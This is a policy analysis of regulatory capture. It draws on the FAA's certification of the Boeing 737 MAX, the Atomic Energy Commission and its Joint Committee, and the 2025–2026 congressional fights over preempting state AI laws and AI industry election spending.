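The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. A unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the unit's members who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

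Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator, and Southwest's first order was for 150 planes. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's tail about four times as far as in the original design, and important FAA officials didn't find out. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

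After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed the problem, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later. The FAA made this decision about how much risk to tolerate without a vote or public comment.

It is less clear that Boeing had captured the FAA. A House committee found in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour on safety questions other than MCAS, which looks like capture. But in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company has little need to deceive an agency it controls. The deception is better evidence of expertise dependence, since the FAA relied on Boeing to tell it what had changed.

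Congress itself widened the delegation to manufacturers. A law signed in October 2018, 24 days before the first MAX crash, required the FAA to let them carry out all the certification tasks they applied for, unless it found a safety or public-interest reason to limit them. Boeing had lobbied for the change, and the Senate had passed the bill by 93 votes to 6. The law came too late to affect the MAX's certification, and Congress reversed parts of the policy in 2020. Still, Congress's decision to give Boeing more freedom weakens the MAX case as evidence that legislatures are safer than agencies.

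### Doubts about an AI agency

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would outmanoeuvre any new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and he preferred to let people sue AI companies. Four months later the two senators jointly proposed an independent licensing body whose staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, so neither seems to have thought the problem was hopeless.

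Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, made a more detailed case against a central regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He argues that officials in a complex technical field find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise, even when nobody is corrupt. He worries more about other industries, because advanced AI could threaten the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, and a single regulator would give them all one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. Ball thinks such conflicts between interest groups are political, so legislatures should settle them openly. He proposes that the government authorise competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits.

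Lobbying by lawyers and doctors is a real risk, but it differs from capture by the AI industry because it would make AI rules stricter than that industry wants. It also isn't limited to agencies. Ball's example of a harmful rule, which requires a licensed professional to review an AI's work, comes from a bill in the Nevada Senate. His better evidence is that Congress hasn't given the bureau that enforces US export controls on AI chips enough money to do the job properly, even though the bureau has had support from both parties. A short-staffed agency has to rely more on the companies it regulates, and in this case the legislature is responsible for the shortage.

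### Whether legislators would know more

An obvious weakness of the arguments from expertise is that legislators usually know even less than agency officials. An agency can hire engineers, run its own tests and draw on what it learned from earlier cases. Most American state legislatures are part-time. The Texas legislature passes about a thousand bills in a 140-day regular session held every two years. Congress works all year, but in 1995 it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical subjects. Even Ball accepts that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired capable people.

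Laffont and Tirole also assume that the agency has time and expertise that Congress lacks. In their model, an agency that might hide evidence is still better than no agency, apart from the cost of running it, because Congress can ignore its reports and be no worse informed than before. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2025) goes further and suggests that governments may use agencies to protect elected officials from capture. In Tai's model, an agency whose policy preferences differ from those of political leaders can sometimes get an outside organisation to produce better information than the leaders could.

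McCarty's model implies the opposite, since its firm does less to regulate itself when the agency disagrees with it. Which of them is right about AI probably depends on what the agency can demand. If it can block an AI model until the company has run certain tests, a company that refuses to run them can't release the model. But if it can only read the results of tests the company has chosen to run, a company that fears bad results can avoid them by not testing. Only the legislature can give an agency the power to block a release, and even that power may not be enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX until it understood MCAS, but it had let Boeing decide how much to disclose about the system.

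## The case that both are captured together, and the history of atomic energy

Some economists and political scientists think the choice between legislatures and agencies matters little, because an industry that captures one usually captures the other too. An American agency gets its powers and money from Congress, and Congress leaves most of the details to a few committees. A committee that favours an industry can make the agency cooperate, and a friendly agency can give the committee reasons to keep favouring the industry.

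The Stanford paper *Communication Policy Reform, Interest Groups, and Legislative Capture* criticises economists, such as Laffont and Tirole, who model a captured agency under a well-meaning legislature. It calls this naive because agencies are generally eager to please the committees that oversee them and set their budgets.

### Subgovernments and an agency with two principals

Political scientists use the terms "subgovernment" and "iron triangle" for a stable alliance of a legislative committee, an agency and an industry. Texas Politics, an online textbook, traces part of the idea to the capture theory of Stigler and Peltzman. The industry gives legislators campaign support and gives the agency information and political backing. The committee protects the agency's budget, and the agency gives the industry contracts, licences and rules it can accept. Hardly anyone else pays attention, so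 the arrangement can last for decades.

Spiller (1990), in *Politicians, Interest Groups, and Regulators*, modelled an agency with two principals, Congress and the industry, each trying to get the agency to act for it. Congress controls budgets and has a say in appointments, while the industry can offer officials jobs later. The politicians in the model pursue their own interests.

A simplified example shows why it matters whether the principals agree. Suppose an official must choose between a strict rule and a loose one, and expects an industry job worth $300,000 for choosing the loose one. If the committee wants the strict rule, it has to offer the official something worth more than $300,000, perhaps promotion or reappointment. If the committee also wants the loose rule, both it and the industry reward the official for choosing that rule, and no one offers a reward for choosing the strict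 one.

In Spiller's model, people will accept a lower salary or do favours for politicians to get an agency post that leads to a well-paid industry job. Politicians can thus collect part of what the industry pays and may not want to stop the payments, hence the words "Let Them Be Bribed" in Spiller's subtitle. But the model doesn't guarantee that Congress and the industry will want the same policy. How often they do is an empirical question, and people who think they usually do often point to atomic energy.

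### The Joint Committee and the Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an agency called the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The Commission had five members and lasted until January 1975. The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives and lasted until 1977.

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which examines whether Congress should copy the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee intelligence, explains why many scholars consider that committee one of the most powerful in the history of Congress. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could write legislation. The same people drafted the House and Senate versions of each bill, so the two chambers seldom disagreed. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the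 annual bills authorising the Atomic Energy Commission's work needed a conference to settle differences, and the conference was made up of Joint Committee members.

The Joint Committee also knew things that other legislators didn't. The law required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", and other committees couldn't see much of the secret data it received. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. The Joint Committee also had about 20 staff, while the law allowed most committees ten.

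From 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy extensively used the legislative veto, a procedure that let Congress cancel certain executive decisions and that the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1983. The committee's senators also held the hearings on new members of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1958 they agreed to confirm John McCone as the Commission's chairman after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run it. McCone later worked with the Joint Committee even against the president's budget policy. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal's *Government of the Atom* (1963), the main study of the Joint Committee, describes this as an integration of legislative and executive power. Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3* is harsher and calls the blurring of the two a major mistake.

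At first the government owned all the reactors and nuclear fuel. In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear power plants and told the Commission, which already made weapons, to encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. The official history published by the agency that later took over nuclear safety, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), concludes that these duties proved incompatible within one agency. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby said the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would kill nuclear power before it was born.

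The Commission set no numerical limit on the risk of reactor accidents it would tolerate. A company could get a construction permit if it gave "reasonable assurance" that it could run the plant "without undue risk" to the public. The chairman of the Commission's outside safety advisers told the Joint Committee in 1956 that whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". A standard like this gives a great deal of power to whoever makes that judgment.

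James Ramey was a lawyer at the Atomic Energy Commission, then ran the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy from 1956 to 1962. The Joint Committee pressed President Kennedy hard to make him a commissioner, although one of the sitting commissioners threatened to resign over it. Ramey served until 1973, longer than any other commissioner, and then became a vice-president of Stone & Webster, an engineering company that built nuclear plants. His career shows how close the Commission, the Joint Committee and the industry were, but not that he traded decisions for a job, since he had promoted nuclear power for years before he joined the company.

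### The Fermi reactor

The Joint Committee did not always back the Commission, and in 1956 the two fought openly over safety. That January, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to make more fuel than it uses. The plant, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was to be built on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that they didn't have enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

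Congress learned of this by accident in June. The House Appropriations Committee, whose relations with the Joint Committee were poor, was questioning the commissioners about a funding request. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, wanted to show that industry was making progress and said he would attend the groundbreaking on August 8, though the Commission hadn't yet decided whether to allow the plant. The day after Strauss testified, another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed what the experts had concluded.

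Murray also described the report to Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee. When the Joint Committee asked for a copy, the Commission offered one only if it stayed confidential, and the Joint Committee refused. Anderson told the governor of Michigan about the report, but the Commission wouldn't give the governor a copy. On August 2 the Commission voted three to one to grant a conditional permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that the Commission would not ordinarily grant one before it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

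Anderson responded with a bill that gave the safety advisers a permanent place in law, made their reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The Commission disliked all three changes, but Anderson attached them to an accident insurance bill that it badly wanted, and Congress passed the package in 1957.

This counts against the view that industry had captured both bodies. Members of the Joint Committee publicised doubts that the Commission had overridden, and then changed the law against its wishes. But their motives were mixed. Anderson and Strauss were bitter enemies. Many of the Democrats also wanted the government to build reactors itself, because they thought the Commission and private industry were moving too slowly. Representative Chet Holifield, who called Strauss's conduct reckless, was at the same time sponsoring a bill to make the Commission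 build six reactors. The Joint Committee was willing to embarrass the Commission and a group of utilities, but it never doubted that the country needed nuclear power soon.

The reforms still mattered because they gave later opponents documents to read and hearings to attend. In 1962 Congress weakened them by allowing a finished plant to start up without a hearing unless somebody asked for one.

Labour unions challenged the Fermi permit, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the Commission. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor, and some of the fuel melted. Almost no radioactivity escaped, so the accident doesn't settle whether the Commission had taken an unreasonable risk.

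### A cap on liability

Anderson's reforms were part of an insurance bill, the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers had offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, when no other American industry had been able to get more than $15 million. Utilities and manufacturers said this wasn't enough. Consolidated Edison was willing to build a plant near New York but not to fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. General Electric told the Joint Committee that it would stop building the Dresden plant in Illinois unless Congress passed a law.

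Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, report that early in 1956 the Commission's staff advised that the decision to ask for government cover should depend on whether the industry would go ahead without it, rather than on any new technical information. That March the Joint Committee held a closed two-day seminar with utilities, manufacturers, insurers, lawyers and the Commission. They discussed what the operators and manufacturers wanted, what the insurers would provide and what the government needed to do. A report by lawyers at Columbia University, released the week before, had argued that protecting the public was as important as protecting companies, and it seems to have influenced the discussion. Most of those present came to support a law.

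The Joint Committee had also asked what a reactor accident might do. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with a study known as WASH-740. It modeled a reactor 30 miles from a large city, much smaller than the ones utilities would order ten years later. In the worst case, the accident would have killed 3,400 people, injured 43,000 and caused $7 billion in property damage. Nobody could calculate how likely this was. Experts who were willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release of radioactivity at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion for each reactor.

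Even if every major release did $7 billion of damage, these odds put the expected damage from one reactor at between $7 and $70,000 a year. Nuclear power looked safe at either figure. But the estimates differed by a factor of 10,000, and there was hardly any experience with large reactors to narrow the range.

The Act added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers and limited total liability for an accident to the combined $560 million. The Commission had at first opposed a fixed limit because it knew of no reliable way to estimate the damage. Walker and Wellock report that Anderson, a former insurance executive, picked the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily because he didn't want to give the industry a "blank check". After an accident as bad as the worst in WASH-740, the $560 million would have covered 8 percent of the property damage and left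 nothing for the dead and injured. Congress could vote more money but was not required to.

The liability cap comes closest to capture of all the decisions about atomic energy in this period. Large companies threatened to stop building, and Congress moved most of the cost of a disaster from them to taxpayers and victims. Insurers would have paid less than 1 percent of the $7 billion. But the industry was not united. Insurers generally opposed a government role in their business, and a panel advising the Joint Committee thought federal insurance might threaten private enterprise. The Act also gave victims some protection, because a utility that had just lost its reactor might not have been able to pay them even $560 million.

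### An unpublished study and larger reactors

The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire in 1967. In 1964 the Commission asked Brookhaven to update WASH-740 for the much larger reactors that companies were planning. The new worst case was as many as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of property damage. The $560 million available under the Act would have covered about 3 percent of the property damage.

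The Commission did not publish the results. In June 1965 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that the damage from such an accident would be no less than the 1957 study had estimated and might in some circumstances be substantially more. Legislators who read the letter knew the estimate had gone up but not by how much. That autumn Congress extended the Act for ten years. The Commission released the study's papers only in 1973, when critics threatened to sue for them. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who went through the Commission's files for his book *The Cult of the Atom* (1982), reported that industry representatives had urged the Commission not to publish.

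The 1965 renewal of the liability law looks worse than the original Act. In 1957 Congress at least had a published estimate of the damage. Eight years later the Commission had a higher estimate and withheld it. The new estimate assumed that every safety system failed, and its analysts couldn't say how likely that was, so the Commission had some reason to fear that people would misread the numbers. But Congress needed to know how large a disaster could be in order to decide who should pay for it.

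The Commission then had trouble keeping up with the industry. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 percent and the regulatory staff by about 50 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The plants were also much bigger than any that had run before. The Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, ordered in 1963, was far larger than the reactors then in operation, and before it started up in 1969 the Commission had issued construction permits for 38 plants that were larger still.

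In 1967 a task force warned that if a large reactor's emergency cooling failed, the molten core might break through the containment building, which engineers had treated as the last barrier protecting the public. The Commission's safety advisers and regulatory staff wanted more research on emergency cooling, but the Commission moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which the Joint Committee also considered urgent. The agency and its overseers both cared more about the next reactor than about testing the ones that utilities were already building, which is enough to explain the choice without bribery or threats.

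### Whether industry captured the government

The theory of joint capture does not easily explain why the industry needed so much persuading. In the early 1950s few utilities were in a hurry to build reactors, which cost far more than coal plants. Officials wanted them built quickly, mainly because they feared losing prestige to the Soviet Union. Murray spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". The Commission offered free research and waived its fuel charges for seven years, and was still rather surprised when five companies or groups of companies had announced plans by August 1955. Manufacturers took large risks of their own only in the 1960s, when General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at fixed prices and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them.

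The historian Brian Balogh argues in *Chain Reaction* (1991) that experts and administrators inside the government created the demand for commercial nuclear power and then had to find companies and voters to support it. Green and Rosenthal also put less weight on industry pressure than on the Joint Committee's "positive sense of mission", which they call the essence of the committee in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Some members also had local reasons. Anderson wanted a seat because atomic energy was important to New Mexico, which has a large government weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

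The liability cap may pass Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the companies asked for protection, threatened to leave and got most of what they wanted. The Fermi permit probably doesn't pass, because Strauss and his colleagues wanted to show that their programme was working, and that explains their vote at least as well as pressure from Detroit Edison does.

By the late 1960s the industry was much bigger and had more to lose. Utilities complained bitterly about licensing delays, and one executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. Yet the average time to get a construction permit rose from about a year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies controlled the agency. Walker and Wellock add that the Commission imposed some requirements over the industry's protests. They are the regulator's own historians and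 might be expected to defend it, but they are just as frank about its failures.

The alliance may even have hurt the industry. *The peculiar politics of nuclear power* (1982), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, discusses the political obstacles that kept nuclear power from becoming the country's main source of electricity. It notes that the Joint Committee and the Commission worked "symbiotically" and made many basic decisions in private. The public had no say in those decisions, and so had little reason to trust them later.

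Joint promotion describes most of this history better than joint capture. The difference may matter little to the public, because a government that badly wants a technology can accept too much risk even without pressure from industry. But it affects what a reformer should fix. For instance, banning former commissioners from industry jobs would not have changed Strauss's wish to see a reactor built.

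The comparison with AI has limits. Fear of losing a technological race is common again, but frontier AI firms don't need a government to persuade them to build models. They also hold most of the technical knowledge, whereas in 1956 the government owned the nuclear fuel and ran the main laboratories. An alliance between AI firms, a committee and an agency would therefore probably give the companies more control than the utilities had.

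### How the alliance broke up

The Commission and the Joint Committee had worked with little interference partly because most people liked nuclear power. That began to change when scientists argued publicly about radioactive fallout from weapons tests in the late 1950s. By 1964 local protests had helped stop a plant in New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California.

In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at a Commission-funded laboratory, attacked the Commission's radiation limits. They estimated that if every American received the permitted dose, 17,000 more people would get cancer each year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most specialists thought this greatly exaggerated the danger from nuclear plants. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of that allowed in gases.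 Still, in June 1971 the Commission proposed to cut the permitted releases by a factor of about 100, and industry representatives protested. Whether or not their numbers were right, Gofman and Tamplin and the publicity they attracted had made the Commission stricter than the industry wanted.

The courts had usually supported the Commission until Congress gave them a new law to apply. The National Environmental Policy Act, passed in December 1969, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. It came out of the Senate Interior Committee, so the Joint Committee had not controlled its wording, although Senator Henry Jackson sat on both. The Commission applied the law as narrowly as it could, to avoid delaying new plants. In July 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, held that the Commission's reading "makes a mockery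 of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry meeting not to expect the Commission to fight the industry's political and commercial battles.

By then the Commission was also in trouble over emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971 its researchers tested a model with a core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water, about 90 percent of which flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. Nobody had expected this result, and it cast doubt on the calculations engineers relied on. It didn't show that real cooling systems would fail, because the model differed from a power reactor in many ways.

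For a time the Commission withheld the results even from the Joint Committee. The Joint Committee was pressing it to license plants faster, and the Commission feared that bad news would weaken support in Congress for the breeder reactor. Although the Joint Committee had a legal right to full information and more staff than almost any other committee, it still depended on the Commission to tell it what had happened in a laboratory in Idaho.

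In June 1971 the Commission issued temporary standards for emergency cooling, which forced some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the standards vague, and some scientists at the government's own laboratories also had doubts. The Commission agreed to hold public hearings, which began in January 1972, took 135 days spread over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule lowered the maximum temperature for the metal casing around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and made other changes that Walker and Wellock call small but important. The hearings damaged the Commission's reputation because they showed the public that its experts disagreed.

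Some members of the Joint Committee did not welcome the disagreement. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory and strongly supported nuclear power, had been raising safety questions. He recalled in his memoirs that Holifield told him it might be time to leave the field if he was worried about reactor safety. Weinberg lost his job at Oak Ridge in 1973.

Congress split the Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and promotion. Critics had long complained that one agency shouldn't do both. Anderson's staff had considered a split after the Fermi dispute but advised against it because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit good people. President Nixon also wanted a split in 1974. After the Arab oil embargo, he asked Congress for a new agency that could license plants faster. A later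 section on protections for agencies discusses whether such a separation works.

The Joint Committee lasted less than three years longer than the Commission. Five of its nine senators retired or lost their seats at the end of 1976. Other committees wanted a share of energy policy, and in January 1977 the House took away the Joint Committee's power over legislation. Congress abolished it that August. The House gave part of the Joint Committee's work to the Interior Committee under Morris Udall, who was much more sceptical of nuclear power than Holifield had been.

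## The case that public attention matters more than the venue, and AI in Congress

The alliance between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Committee lasted while few people followed nuclear policy and fell apart after many began to. Some political scientists think this pattern is general, and that an industry's chances of getting its way depend less on whether a legislature or an agency decides than on whether voters are paying attention.

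### Quiet politics and the status quo

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which an investor tries to buy a company against its managers' wishes. He found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted. Germany's 2001 takeover law, for instance, let boards defend their companies against unwanted bids. Takeovers mattered a great deal to managers but hardly at all to most voters, so politicians could win few votes by mastering the subject. Most deferred to the managers, who knew it best.

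Executive pay angered voters and got heavy newspaper coverage, and politicians were more willing to act against managers' wishes than they were on takeovers, although managers presumably knew just as much about pay. Culpepper concludes that business loses power as an issue gains salience, meaning attention from the general public.

Culpepper's argument applies to both legislators and agency officials, because neither has much reason to resist an industry on a subject the public doesn't follow. It would also explain why both sides of the debate over venues have good examples. Hardly any voters knew at the time that Congress had passed the derivatives law of 2000, or that the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. If Culpepper is right, moving an obscure decision about AI testing from an agency to a congressional committee would benefit the public very little.

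In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009) give another reason why an industry might fail to get a law it wants. They randomly sampled 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington around 2000 and followed them for four years. Policy didn't change on about 60 percent of them, and the side with more money didn't win much more often. One reason is that existing policy reflects earlier fights. Wealthy groups have usually got much of what they want before the lobbying starts, so lobbying mostly protects the status quo.

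Defenders of the status quo also have an easier job. Suppose a bill has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, with a 70 percent chance at each of these four stages. Its chance of passing all four is about 24 percent. Opponents can cut this to 12 percent by halving the bill's chance at a single stage. To double the 24 percent, supporters would have to raise the chance at all four stages to about 83 percent.

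Baumgartner and his colleagues also found that rich and poor groups often lobby on the same side, and that most sides have some wealthy members. Rival funders can then offset each other's influence, much as organised opponents can outbid a firm in Grossman and Helpman's model, but only on questions where they disagree. If two AI companies fight over whether states may regulate them, but both prefer a narrow definition of a dangerous model, nobody is paying to argue for a broader one.

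### Preemption from July 2025 to November 2026

Preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, is a useful test of these ideas. Many technology companies want it, and it has attracted more attention than almost any other question in AI policy.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of about a thousand pages that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. The moratorium received much more scrutiny in the Senate. State attorneys general and Republican governors campaigned against it, and a compromise between the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn collapsed within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case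 for One AI Rulebook* (2026) begins its history of the dispute with this defeat.

The vote makes the opposition look more united than it was. Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it because by then it was certain to lose. But the sequence fits Culpepper's theory well, since the moratorium passed the House when few people had noticed it and failed in the Senate after many had.

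Republicans tried again that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but gave up in early December. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

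The order is evidence against the view that the venue hardly matters. Preemption was at least as prominent in December as in July, and Congress had just refused it again, but the president could act alone. The companies got something from the White House that they couldn't get from Congress, though much less than the moratorium would have given them, because an executive order can't cancel a state law.

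In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Blackburn, who had led the Senate effort to remove the moratorium, now had her own draft of what she called "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The draft would put a duty of care on AI developers and, as the National Law Review explained, override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

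The most serious attempt came from two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI. Trahan wrote that she decided to support a bill after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms:

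- For three years, states could not regulate the development of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them.
- Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defined much as California's SB 53 does.
- Developers that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group had already begun advertising in Trahan's home state to urge her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

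On July 23 the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from the broader draft. The Act's preemption clause would stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve any state law more protective than the federal one.

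By late November the sponsors had not released the revised text. Congress had not passed the bill in any form, and unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. The sponsors will then have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

In under eighteen months, the main preemption proposal in the House had gone from a ten-year ban on state AI laws, with no federal rules in return, to a federal minimum that states could exceed. This is a major setback for companies that want a single national rulebook, and most of it happened in public. The election may have influenced Trahan's last change, but safety groups had been pressing her for it since at least June.

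### The election money

AI companies, their executives and their investors also tried to influence who would sit in Congress by funding two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes both networks. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its other large donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic.

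Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the nonprofit not spend any of it on elections.

Published totals for this money vary widely because they measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) totals donations, while White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) totals super PAC spending. White's total also includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much as the AI industry.

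| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs together | White |
| Over $180 million | Gifts from AI firms and donors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, using White's tracker |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two AI networks in the primaries | Sledge |
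| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending in the general election | Stan |

The $180 million shows how much AI donors care about policy. It includes money from both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's, so it does not all support a single set of demands.

Companies disclose much less spending on lobbying. In their filings to Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, the last full year on record, which was about four times what Anthropic spent in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million, and Alphabet and Microsoft each spend more than $9 million in a typical year, but those three also lobby on tax, competition, privacy and many other issues. Trade groups lobby for the companies as well. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through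 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster people would adopt AI.

The most expensive fight over AI was a June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, roughly $23 million in total. Sledge, working from federal records, puts the total at $21.3 million. If the $8.1 million figure is right, even the lower total leaves about $13 million spent for Bores, considerably more than was spent against him.

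Bores finished second. Leading the Future had kept a prominent critic out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", a remark that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes from The Intercept. If he is right, campaign spending can backfire in a way that lobbying on an obscure clause does not, because millions of dollars of advertising against one candidate lead reporters to ask who paid for it and why.

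The AI networks were much more cautious after the primaries. By late October, Sledge found, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline". In October Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

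### Reading the defeats

These results count against the idea that an industry can buy legislation as cheaply as Grossman and Helpman's model allows. Congress didn't pass preemption even though Leading the Future started with about $100 million, lobbyists had been asking for preemption since 2025, and the president supported it.

The election results are weaker evidence. Graham was a Republican in a year when Democrats won both chambers. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, so Public First's Republicans did badly too, although voters who wanted to punish candidates for opposing AI regulation would have had no reason to reject them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

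When voters thought about AI, many thought about data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape important races, and on election day voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A candidate could satisfy these voters by promising lower electricity bills without mentioning catastrophic risk. Congress seems to have noticed that the two issues are separate. In mid-September the House passed a bill about who should pay for the power that data centres use. At the time, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

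Congress hadn't passed a federal AI safety law by early December, so a company that wants no such law may have done quite well. Before the August recess, Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session to work on AI legislation and said he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he was negotiating with John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Some House Democrats wanted to delay the next recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

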